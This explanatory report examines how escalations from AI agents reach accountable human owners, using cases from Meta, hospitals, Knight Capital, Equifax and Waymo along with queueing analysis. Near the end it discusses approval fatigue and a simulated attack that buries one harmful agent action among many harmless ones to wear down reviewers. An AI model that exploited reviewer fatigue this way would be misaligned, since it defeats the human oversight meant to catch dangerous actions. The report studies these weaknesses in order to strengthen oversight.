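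The effort of answering a request can matter more than the number of people who receive it. If reading a dull contract takes effort worth 80% of what each of two managers gains from having it settled, both leave it unanswered 64% of the time. A clear request that takes a minute to judge is less likely to go unanswered, even when the same people receive it.

The model assumes that everyone has the same costs and benefits, knows how many others there are, and cares only about their own payoff. *Let George Do It*, an experiment with groups of two to eight people, drops the last assumption and looks for the attitudes that lead people to help. The model also leaves out people who never see the message. In the model, a lone recipient always acts, but only 38% of lone recipients replied to the student looking for the library, and they had no duty to help.

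A lone owner who is often away can do worse than a group. If she misses requests 20% of the time, more go unanswered than the 13% for the group of five in the table. The group's figure stays at 13% even if its members are sometimes away at different times, because those who are present know that others may be away and act more often. A named owner therefore needs a backup, whom the software contacts if she does not acknowledge the request in time.

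The same game has another stable outcome, in which the same person always acts. If everyone knows that Ana handles these requests, Ben gains nothing by stepping in. Ana knows he won't, so she does better by acting than by letting the request lapse. Naming an owner removes both unanswered requests and duplicated work, because Ana and Ben then know who will act.

In an interview with Swearingen (2004), Barron says that naming someone also gives that person more to lose by ignoring the request, because answering it is now their job. Barron advises help desks to make it "crystal clear" who has to respond, however many copies of a request go out.

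### Naming one reviewer at Meta

Meta tested this on real work in spring 2023, in the third trial that Rigby and colleagues report. Engineers there can ask a whole team to review a code change without naming a reviewer. Some do so because any member could review the change, and others because they are changing another team's code and do not know whom to ask. The researchers suspected that each team member was thinking "someone else will probably review this".

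Researchers randomly split 12,500 authors into two equal groups. In the control group, the software left requests addressed only to a team unchanged. In the other group, it added one named reviewer to these requests, drawn at random from the three people it ranked as most suitable.

Time in review fell by 11.6%. This measure includes the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer or under review, but not the time its author spends reworking it. The researchers also checked whether the named reviewers were rushing, but found no significant difference in the time spent looking at each change. Meta then adopted the new system for all team-only requests.

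Authors were assigned at random, so those with urgent changes, difficult code or slow colleagues were about equally likely to land in either group. With thousands of authors in each group, such differences should nearly cancel out. The remaining systematic difference was the added reviewer, which very probably caused the faster reviews.

The reason it worked is less certain. The added person was both named and well suited to the job, so some of the gain may have come from finding a better reviewer rather than from ending the wait for a volunteer. To separate the two effects, Meta would have needed a third group in which the software named a team member at random.

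One developer complained that named requests would pull people away from other reviews. The researchers looked at changes that already had an individual reviewer and found no significant slowdown, but they did not check the team-only requests in the control group, which competed for the same reviewers. If those requests slowed down because reviewers prioritized requests that named them, the 11.6% figure overstates what a company would gain by naming someone on every request.

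The trial measured speed, so a company cannot learn from it how many requests would otherwise have gone unanswered or whether the named reviewers made better decisions.

### Alerts sent to two clinicians

*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) reported worse follow-up when an alert also went to a second person, though adding one looks like an obvious safeguard. The study followed 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans and X-rays at a US Veterans Affairs medical centre in Houston and its satellite clinics, from November 2007 to June 2008.

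The clinician who ordered the test always received the alert. If that clinician was a trainee, a subspecialist or covering for a colleague, the system also alerted the patient's regular primary care provider. About half of the alerts went to two people. The researchers counted an alert as acknowledged if either recipient opened it within two weeks, and as followed up if either took action, such as ordering another test, within four weeks.

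| | One clinician alerted | Two clinicians alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 589 | 607 |
| Nobody opened the alert | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| Nobody followed up in time | 6.6% | 8.7% |

Alerts sent to two people went unopened twice as often as alerts sent to one, even though either recipient could open them. The difference in missed follow-up was smaller, with a raw odds ratio of about 1.35, and could be chance (p = 0.17). It became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as the type of scan and whether the radiologist had also spoken to a clinician. The adjusted odds of missed follow-up were 1.99 times as high with two recipients (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48), so much of the apparent effect depends on the adjustment.

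Singh and colleagues suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other was dealing with the result. When they telephoned clinicians about alerts with no recorded response, seven volunteered that somebody else was responsible. The consequences could be serious, since 11 of the 92 results without timely follow-up led to a new cancer diagnosis.

The comparison still cannot establish that the second alert caused the missed follow-up, because the hospital sent alerts twice when the person ordering the test was not the patient's regular provider, and those cases were probably harder to follow up anyway. Trainees, for example, spent only half a day to a day in the clinic every two weeks, and 49% of the alerts on tests they had ordered went unopened, compared with 14% for attending physicians. Follow-up can also be missed when a patient is handed over between a specialist and a primary care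 provider, however many alerts the system sends.

Statistical adjustment can remove the influence of differences that the researchers recorded accurately, but not of those they missed or recorded only roughly. A hospital could settle the question by randomly choosing, for each test ordered by a trainee, whether to alert the regular provider as well. Until someone does this, it will remain unclear whether the second alert does harm, has no effect, or even helps in cases that would otherwise have gone worse.

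### Shared inboxes and chat channels

A shared inbox or chat channel is more like the intercom than the street, because everyone knows that others have the request but nobody can see whether they are dealing with it. The best evidence for a remedy comes from the Meta trial, which supports putting one person's name on each request and letting the rest of the team see it. In an email, the owner would go in the "To" field and everyone else in "Cc". Barron told Swearingen that copying people probably wouldn't spread responsibility, because nobody expects them to reply, but he had not tested this.

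Sending each manager a separate message that looks personal might also raise the reply rate. But two managers may then review the same order without knowing it, and one may approve it while the other rejects it. The software would need a rule for which answer counts, and the managers would soon learn that a personal-looking message doesn't mean nobody else was asked.

A channel should show whether anyone has taken on a request and when it expires. Blair and colleagues suggest that people who open an old message may assume somebody has already dealt with it, so a manager who opens the 19:30 request at 19:37 should still see "undecided, expires 19:40". Showing only who has read the message could backfire, because if six colleagues have seen a request and none has replied, the seventh may conclude it does not need an answer.

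Making people's responses visible may also help. The Psychologist describes experiments with 86 students in an online forum for people in distress. The students were less likely to reply when a counter showed 30 other users online than when it showed one, but reminding them of their social reputation reversed the effect. A channel that shows who settled each request might have a similar effect, though it might also encourage people to approve requests quickly just to be seen answering.

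The list of recipients should be short, and its members should know who on it can decide. In experiments from the early 1970s that Blair and colleagues cite, Leonard Bickman found that bystanders who were unable to help did not discourage others from helping. A procurement manager who knows that the IT engineer on the list cannot approve spending has less reason to wait for him to respond.

The requests in these experiments came from students, engineers and a hospital's record system, not from an AI agent, and people may treat an agent differently. They may feel less guilty about ignoring software than about ignoring a colleague, or assume that an automated message has gone to everyone. On the other hand, an agent can address every request to a named person and track the replies without tiring.

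A company with enough escalations could test whether naming a reviewer helps by copying Meta's design. It would send half of its agents' requests, chosen at random, to the team alone. The other half would go to the same team with one member named, drawn at random from everyone on duty with the authority to decide, so that the effect of naming someone isn't confused with the effect of finding a better reviewer. For each half, the company should record how many requests expire undecided and how long the others take, and have someone recheck a sample of the decisions.

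## How does an escalation come to have no owner?

Naming one person helps only if that person still works there, knows the job is theirs and has the power to decide. In the Friday case, the settings file may have been correct when somebody wrote it in January, but by June one procurement manager has moved to logistics and the other's approval limit has fallen to 40,000 euros. The agent keeps sending them 60,000-euro orders that neither can approve.

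The best-documented cases come from a stockbroker, a credit reporting company and a hospital system. None involved an AI agent, but they are still useful because each time a correct warning arrived and the fault lay in how people had divided the work.

### Nobody was ever assigned

Many companies have no reliable record of who is responsible for a piece of software. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation that rents servers, databases and other resources from Amazon. It could have labelled each resource with its owner, but it did not use the standard owner or team labels.

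The record of who created a resource often doesn't show who owns it either, because employees share accounts and automated programs set up much of the infrastructure. Gilat and colleagues never count a program as an owner. They trace its work to the code change or work ticket that triggered it, and then to the people named there. Agents need the same rule. If a purchasing agent starts a second agent to compare suppliers, and the second agent sends its questions to whoever started it, the questions go to the purchasing agent, which has no authority to answer them.

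Outsiders can also take over abandoned resources. Gilat and colleagues cite research that found more than 20,000 hijacked cloud resources that companies had given up but still referred to. Something similar could happen to an escalation address. If the company cancels the emergency phone's number and the operator reissues it, a stranger starts receiving the approval requests.

### The owner is on leave or has left

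When a patient in the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system is harmed or nearly harmed, a local team may write a root cause analysis, an investigation of what led to the event. In *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020) reviewed 214 of these reports on outpatient delays from 2013 to 2018. In 88 of them, health software, or the way staff used it, had contributed to a late diagnosis. Of the late diagnoses, 55 were cancers. The median delay was six months, and the longest was five years.

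In 34 of the 88 cases, the system sent a notification and nobody acted on it. One set of biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave, and nobody was covering her inbox. Some imaging results went to a trainee doctor who had finished the rotation and left. The software delivered both messages to valid accounts, so it reported no failure.

Naming a substitute did not always solve the problem, because a substitute also needs time for the work. One covering clinician received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. Over an eight-hour day, that is a notification every two and a half minutes, on top of seeing patients.

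A central list of outstanding results can catch what individual inboxes miss, but somebody has to work through it promptly. In five cases, a tracking system eventually led to follow-up, but the diagnosis was still late.

Hospitals wrote these reports because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how often absence causes a missed result. Powell and colleagues found inadequate cover in 18 of the 88 cases and overload in 20, and many cases had several causes.

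### The message goes to a mailing list

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight lost more than $460 million after nobody acted on 97 emails. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

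At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of employees emails that identified an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, the eighth server handled 212 customer orders with the old function, Power Peg. Power Peg used to stop when an order was complete, but Knight had since moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested the function. So the server kept buying and selling, making four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

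According to the SEC, Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Diffusion of responsibility may also have played a part, but a single recipient might have ignored the messages too. Knight needed to decide that this type of message required action, and then assign someone to act on it.

Even then, the emails might not have been enough, because the reader had to know what Power Peg was and why it mattered, but there were almost 90 minutes to ask. Knight had no supervisory procedures for handling a serious incident, and once trading began it relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the servers stayed connected to the market. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers malfunction too.

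An AI agent's requests can end up in the same position. If a company sends both routine notices and approval requests to purchasing@company.example, employees learn to ignore the address. Approval requests should have their own address and someone whose job includes answering them.

### The warning falls between two teams

On 8 March 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security warned companies about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. The next day, the security team at Equifax, one of the largest US credit reporting companies, forwarded the warning to more than 400 employees and told those responsible to install the fix within 48 hours.

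A 2019 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the developer who knew Equifax was using the vulnerable software was not on the mailing list for the security alert. The developer's manager received the alert but did not forward it. In May 2017, attackers got in through a web page where consumers disputed their credit records, and Equifax did not notice them until late July. The breach affected 148 million people, more than half of American adults.

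Equifax had no clear lines of authority in its IT management, which left a gap between making IT policy and carrying it out, according to a 14-month investigation by Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee (*Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*, 2018). The company had also let more than 300 security certificates expire. One had been expired for 19 months, so Equifax could not see the attackers taking data out.

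If a repair depends on one of 400 recipients guessing who needs the warning, the company has not made anyone responsible for the repair. Blaming only the manager who did not forward the warning would therefore be too simple.

An escalation can also end up without an owner when only two people are involved. In one of the Veterans Affairs cases, a skin specialist reviewed a patient's records remotely and told the primary care doctor that the patient should be seen in person. Neither ordered the appointment, because local practice varied and it was unclear whose job it was. Powell and colleagues found unclear responsibility for follow-up in 11 of their 88 cases.

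A handover is safer if the sender stays responsible until a named person accepts it. Under that rule, Equifax's security team would have had to list every system that used Apache Struts and follow up on each one until somebody confirmed the repair. This is more work than sending an email, but it would have shown which systems nobody had taken responsibility for. It would also have required Equifax to know where it used the software.

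When an escalation involves two companies, they may have no shared manager to decide who should act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), warns that interactions between agents from different organisations can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent disagree about a delivery. Each can escalate to its own company, but each company may then wait for the other to act. The companies could use the supply contract to name a person on each side and specify which of them must call first.

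### The owner cannot decide

Equifax also shows that naming an owner is not enough. Its security team could tell people to install the fix, but it didn't run the systems. If Equifax had named its head of security as the owner of the warning, that person would still have needed the power to make the people who ran the systems install the fix, or to take the web page offline until they did.

Jarmak says responsibility should be assigned only where control exists. A company can check this for each type of escalation by asking what the owner would do if a colleague refused to carry out the decision. If the owner could only send another email, the company should choose someone more senior or give the owner more authority.

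A person can also lose authority without anyone changing the agent. When finance lowers a manager's limit to 40,000 euros, the settings file still lists the manager for larger orders. A router that looks up the limit in the finance system each time is safer than one that relies on a copy.

### Registers of owners

Years before companies widely deployed AI agents, Facebook (now Meta) assigned owners to many millions of source-code files, database tables and other items, as *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes. Facebook already had standard processes for items with no owner, but it was harder to determine whether a recorded owner was still the most suitable one.

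Job owners changed often at Facebook, which recorded roughly 10,000 changes of owner in four months among about 100,000 scheduled data-processing jobs. Some of these changes came from an effort to improve the records, so the normal rate was probably lower.

Facebook's Ownesty software searched activity logs to see who had been working with an item. It compared the candidates using a model trained on earlier suggestions that people had accepted or rejected. It then proposed an owner with an explanation, and a person could accept or refuse. Sometimes there was no good candidate because the most suitable person had just left the company. Ahlgren and colleagues do not report how often the suggestions were right.

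Gilat and colleagues measured this for their own system, in which AI agents search work tickets, code history and access logs. They tested it on 100 cloud resources and compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could access the organisation's live systems but had no prior knowledge of how the organisation worked.

| | Their system | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the related people and teams it found | 92.1% | 54.8% |
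| Share of its suggestions that the records supported | 86.6% | 77.4% |

Both measures give more weight to people who build or run a resource than to people who once mentioned it. The first leaves out anyone both systems missed. The test covered one organisation, and the researchers work for Sola Security, a security vendor.

For escalations, this kind of search is best used to suggest names. The engineer who built the ordering system may know it better than anyone but have no authority over a 60,000 euro purchase. If the search lists five people connected with the system, the escalation still has no owner until one of them accepts the job.

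The time companies lose to missing owners is hard to estimate. Gilat and colleagues cite a vendor's survey of 300 cybersecurity and IT professionals. About half spent at least as much time coordinating repairs, including finding the owner, as analysing the risk. The survey concerned security problems, not agents' requests, and vendors have a commercial interest in such figures.

### Sponsors for AI agents

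Microsoft now requires a sponsor for every agent identity, the account an agent uses to sign in to a company's systems. According to Microsoft, a sponsor understands what the agent is for and decides whether it is still needed, but has no technical control of it. Separate technical administrators, whom Microsoft calls owners, manage the agent's credentials and can re-enable it after someone disables it.

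A sponsor is responsible for the agent, while the owner of an escalation is responsible for one decision. The purchasing agent's sponsor might be the warehouse planner who asked for it, but the planner can't approve large orders, so the register needs to name both the sponsor and the escalation owner.

| Register entry | For the purchasing agent | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The warehouse planner | The planner moves or leaves |
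| Owner of orders of 50,000 euros or more | The head of purchasing | The job or its approval limit changes |
| Backup | A procurement manager with the same limit | The manager goes on leave, moves or leaves |
| Last confirmed | The date on which each person last accepted the role | At every regular check |

Microsoft also allows a group to be the sponsor, in which case every member has a sponsor's rights. The agent then still has a sponsor when one member leaves, but a group can also recreate the problem with the mailing list, where no particular person has to respond. A company that uses a group should still name one member who has to respond.

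It is not entirely clear what happens when an agent's sponsor leaves. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes an automatic transfer of sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. Simform, a software company, concluded from the more detailed instructions that the transfer happens only if the customer has set up a task for it. A company can check what its own systems do by creating a harmless agent, making a test account its sponsor, and then processing that account as if an employee had left.

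Even when the transfer is automatic, the new sponsor may not know they have the role. In other guidance, Microsoft warns that without the extra set-up, the agents pass to the manager without notice and keep all their permissions. To prevent such unannounced transfers, Microsoft offers tasks that email the manager and any cosponsors when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves.

Managers can also inherit more agents than they can look after. If ten employees each sponsor four agents and three of those employees leave, their manager gains 12 agents, some of which the manager may never have heard of. This could easily happen in a team that experiments a lot, because, according to Simform, agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio start with their maker as sponsor. The manager should have to accept each agent, pass it to someone else or retire it.

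Rencore, which sells software for overseeing Microsoft systems, counts sponsors whose accounts are disabled. Any company can make the same check by comparing its register with its list of current staff every night.

### Regular checks and suspension

Staff records show when somebody leaves, but not when a project ends or a manager stops dealing with a supplier. Only the people involved can report that, so the company has to ask them from time to time.

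How often the register needs checking depends on how quickly it goes out of date. Suppose 10% of its correct entries become wrong every four months, roughly the pace of change at Facebook, and only the regular check corrects them. With a yearly check, about 27% of entries (1 − 0.9³) are wrong just before the check, and about 14% are wrong on an average day. With a monthly check, fewer than 3% are ever wrong at once. The checks can be less frequent if the staff system handles departures automatically.

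People may confirm without thinking, especially if they sponsor many agents. A better check is to ask them something only an informed person would know, such as which supplier the agent ordered from most last month. Sending a test request is better still, because it shows whether the owner receives it and answers in time.

Some companies go further and make an agent's access expire unless somebody renews it. *Control 2.26*, part of a governance framework for financial firms, sets a maximum period for many agents' access and requires a person to approve each renewal with a business reason. A forgotten agent then loses its access without anyone having to find it. Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists a default policy for inactive agents, but an agent without an owner may still be active every day, so such a policy could miss it.

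Suspending an agent that is halfway through paying suppliers can itself do harm. The company could first warn the sponsor, the backup and their manager, then stop the agent from taking new tasks, and withdraw its access once someone has dealt with the unfinished ones. Requests already waiting for an answer need a new owner at the start of this process, because suspending the agent doesn't settle them. The technical administrators should have to record a new sponsor before switching the agent back on.

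Changing the owner of an open request can also leave the previous owner able to act on it. Suppose the head of purchasing hands an order to a deputy, who rejects it. An hour later, the head approves the order from the old message on a phone. Jarmak describes a safeguard for programs that share work. Each reassignment gets a new number, and the system refuses any change that carries an old one. If approvals worked this way, the button in the old message would stop working as soon as the deputy took over.

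## How many escalations can people handle?

Even an owner with full authority can handle only so many requests. When too many arrive, some expire before the owner gets to them. If the owner reads faster to keep up, they approve more bad requests. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a similar pattern in patent offices. When a promotion cut the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid on average.

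### How long requests wait

Suppose both procurement managers are on duty and a review takes five minutes on average. Each manager can complete 12 requests an hour (the service rate), so together they can complete 24. If 18 requests arrive each hour (the arrival rate), they take up 75% of the managers' capacity. Queueing theorists call this share the utilisation.

Requests can wait a long time even when utilisation is below 100%, because they arrive unevenly and some reviews run long. A manager with nothing to do at 10:00 can't use the time to review an order that arrives at 10:30.

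Besanson uses a standard formula for the average wait before a review starts:

W = P / (cμ − λ)

Here λ is the arrival rate, μ is the service rate of one reviewer, and c is the number of reviewers. The denominator, cμ − λ, is the reviewers' spare capacity. P is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a new request arrives. With two reviewers, P = 2ρ² / (1 + ρ), where ρ is the utilisation.

At 18 requests an hour, P is 0.64, so 64% of requests have to wait. The managers have spare capacity for six more requests an hour, so a request that has to wait does so for a sixth of an hour on average, or ten minutes. The average wait over all requests is about six minutes. The share that waits longer than a time t is P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t), which gives the fourth column below.

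| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Wait longer than ten minutes | Expire, if waiting requests lapse after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 2 minutes | 5% | 2% |
| 18 | 75% | 6 minutes | 24% | 7% |
| 22 | 92% | 26 minutes | 63% | 12% |
| 23 | 96% | 56 minutes | 79% | 14% |

Going from 18 to 22 requests an hour adds less than a quarter to the managers' work but makes the average wait four times as long. One more request an hour doubles the wait again. At 24 or more, the queue keeps growing, so the average wait never stabilizes.

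Besanson's formula assumes that every request stays in the queue until somebody reviews it. In the purchasing case, a request expires after 600 seconds, which shortens the wait for those behind it. The last column accounts for expiry, using the same assumptions about arrivals and reviews, and assumes that a manager can finish any review that has started. Far fewer requests expire than the fourth column suggests, but at 22 requests an hour, about one in eight still expires before anyone looks at it. More would expire if the 600 seconds had to cover the review as well.

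Besanson considers an escalation too slow if the expected wait exceeds the reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. But if the window is ten minutes, a load of 18 requests an hour passes this test with an average wait of six minutes, even though almost a quarter of the requests wait longer than ten. A company would do better to limit the share of requests that wait too long.

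The company also has to account for the managers' other work. At 75% utilisation, each manager spends 45 minutes of every hour on the agent's requests. If they need half their time for other work, their combined capacity falls to 12 requests an hour, and they can't keep up with 18. Reviews may also take longer than planned. At the six minutes in Besanson's sample settings, two full-time managers can complete 20 requests an hour, so with a load of 22, the backlog would grow by two orders every hour.

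For this reason, Besanson argues that a company can't choose its escalation rules separately from its staffing. Lowering the approval limit from 50,000 to 30,000 euros as a safety measure also commits the managers to more reviews.

The waits in the table are long-run averages. At 23 requests an hour, a queue that starts empty would take days of continuous work to reach the 56-minute average, so managers who clear their backlog every evening would see shorter waits. But the formula treats requests as independent, and agents often send them in bursts, which would make waits longer. If a supplier raises its prices, every agent that buys from it may need approval on the same morning.

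### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it could cross, and waited for a reply.

These requests from a driverless car work much like a purchasing agent's. The car proposes an action and waits for a person to confirm it. Waiting can also do harm, because a stationary car can block the road.

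Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals were out by noon, but that its cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 17:00, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stood at junctions where the signals were out and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 17:55.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company said it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages. By December, the fleet was much larger, and a rule that produced a manageable number of requests from a few cars could overwhelm the staff.

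Press and official accounts differ on how many cars stopped. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county's transport authority, SFCTA, to over 1,500 stalled vehicles. Waymo's filing shows that this is the number of stops rather than cars. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials also described the figure as stoppages.

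Some of these stops happened because cars were stuck in traffic or behind another vehicle, not because of the confirmation backlog. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two.

### Seventy assistants and a 53-minute call

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also gives 70 as the number on duty. KQED reports that Waymo "employs" 70, but it must employ more, because the service runs day and night. Staffing may have been different on the night of the power cut.

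It's impossible to work out how busy these assistants normally are, because driverless-car companies keep secret how often remote staff help their cars. All seven companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose this, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

An example with invented rates shows how a team of this size could become overloaded. Suppose each reply takes 30 seconds, so 70 assistants can give 8,400 replies an hour. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, the assistants are busy 36% of the time and hardly any car waits. If the 829 cars in the blackout area then start sending ten requests an hour each, the total rises to about 10,500 an hour, a quarter more than the team can answer. A large shared team copes well when cars run into trouble at different times, but much less well when one event affects hundreds of them at once.

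The city's emergency dispatchers also had trouble getting through by phone. Between about 15:00 and 20:00, they made 31 calls to Waymo's first-responder line and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. California law now requires a human to answer such a line within 30 seconds.

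These delays affected emergencies. A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew, and a dispatcher who called about it was still on hold ten minutes later. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that the mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly and got through almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

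According to SFCTA, Waymo said the same surge in requests caused both the slow replies to its cars and the delays on the phone line. The phone line was supposed to help when a car got stuck, but it was least available when the most cars were stuck. A company that gives its managers an emergency number should check whether the people who answer it also handle the ordinary queue.

A similar problem had occurred during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls to the same line over several hours and spent 38 minutes on them without getting an effective response. The mayor had to step in that time as well.

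### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more information, so they send fewer confirmation requests. One person's decision about the region replaces hundreds of separate decisions about junctions. Waymo's product director told the March 2026 hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Wang reports.

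Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It gave the phone operators more training, introduced a system for prioritizing problems, and improved its arrangements for bringing in extra staff. At the hearing, it would not give the number of extra staff or say when its capacity would increase.

Marking a blackout region removes the human check at every dark junction in it. This is reasonable if the cars cross safely without confirmation, and most of the 7,000 crossings suggest they usually do. But Waymo has not published how often an assistant told a car not to cross, and the company would need that figure to judge how much safety the check provided.

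The extra training and staffing could help in any emergency, but the blackout marking and the new alert help only when traffic signals fail. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the mayor called for statewide rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, after Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July. A company that has prepared for one surge can still have too few people for the next if it has a different cause.

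### How well people judge a long run of requests

A reviewer who receives a request on time can still answer it carelessly. People scrutinize approval requests less as they handle more of them, which is called approval fatigue. The largest test of this with an AI agent is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that asks the user to approve commands before it runs them in manual mode, while an automated check reviews them in "auto mode".

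Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automated check blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Anthropic also compared the two case by case, and the full breakdown can be calculated from its figures.

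| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. But people might do better if the check handled the routine requests and left them only a few to read.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check was equally accurate throughout. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

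Testers who had seen few requests still let through more than four in five dangerous commands, so tiredness can't be the main explanation. They may have had too little information or expected every command to be safe. Giving reviewers more breaks would not solve either problem.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to other settings, because the testers were working on somebody else's code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged. A developer whose own files are at risk, or a manager who will have to explain a 60,000 euro order, would probably read more carefully. Anthropic was also studying its own product, shortly before making auto mode the default for many customers. The study counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A buyer would also need to know how often this one stops safe work.

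The problem also seems to occur in ordinary use, according to Anthropic's records. Users approve 97% of permission requests, though most of these are probably harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. People who find approval requests a nuisance can turn them off, and then nobody reviews the rare dangerous action.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

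A company could test its own reviewers in the same way by occasionally inserting a harmless dummy request that breaks a rule, such as an order to a banned supplier, and recording how often they reject it at different times of day. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, or they may feel tricked when they find out.

### When more review makes things worse

If reviewers get worse as requests pile up, a company can make its system less safe by escalating more. Turan showed this in a simulation that used the 125 coding-agent actions the three simulated reviewers had labelled. A program gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a threshold. Turan varied the threshold and counted how many dangerous actions got through.

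The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, which Turan calls capacity. After that, the chance of a correct decision falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 35th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

An agent that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through without review, but one that escalates too much uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless actions, and the reviewer then approves dangerous ones. The best threshold is in between.

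| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. If the reviewer's accuracy didn't depend on the number of requests, escalating more could never let more danger through. The curve also has no recovery, so breaks wouldn't restore the simulated reviewer's accuracy. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with real people.

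Anthropic's study supports part of the assumption, since its testers caught less later on. But they started at 17%, while Turan's reviewer starts at 100%. Reviewers who start that low have little accuracy to lose, so overloading them would do less harm than in the simulation, and having them would bring less benefit. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to what share a company should escalate, but they are better evidence that it should test more than one threshold.

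An attacker could also exploit fatigue by burying one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a system that escalated 88% of routine actions let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that escalated 26% of routine actions stopped the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. With 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either rule. Escalating less delays the reviewer's fatigue, but a patient attacker can still cause it, so the company should also limit how many requests one agent can send.

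Two managers who keep up with their queue could still have this problem. At 18 requests an hour, each reviews nine, so a manager who starts at 09:00 would reach the 50th at about 14:30. Nobody knows whether managers reading purchase orders tire as quickly as testers approving commands, but short waits alone don't show that a review system is working.

### Fewer requests, better requests

The table below applies Besanson's formula to five ways of running the purchasing case at 22 requests an hour.

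| Change | Mean wait | Wait longer than ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 63% |
| Halve the requests | 1.3 minutes | 3% |
| Add a third manager | 1.6 minutes | 4% |
| Cut the average review from five minutes to four | 4.7 minutes | 16% |
| Let an AI reviewer settle the easiest 60%, with the rest taking ten minutes each | 12 minutes | 36% |

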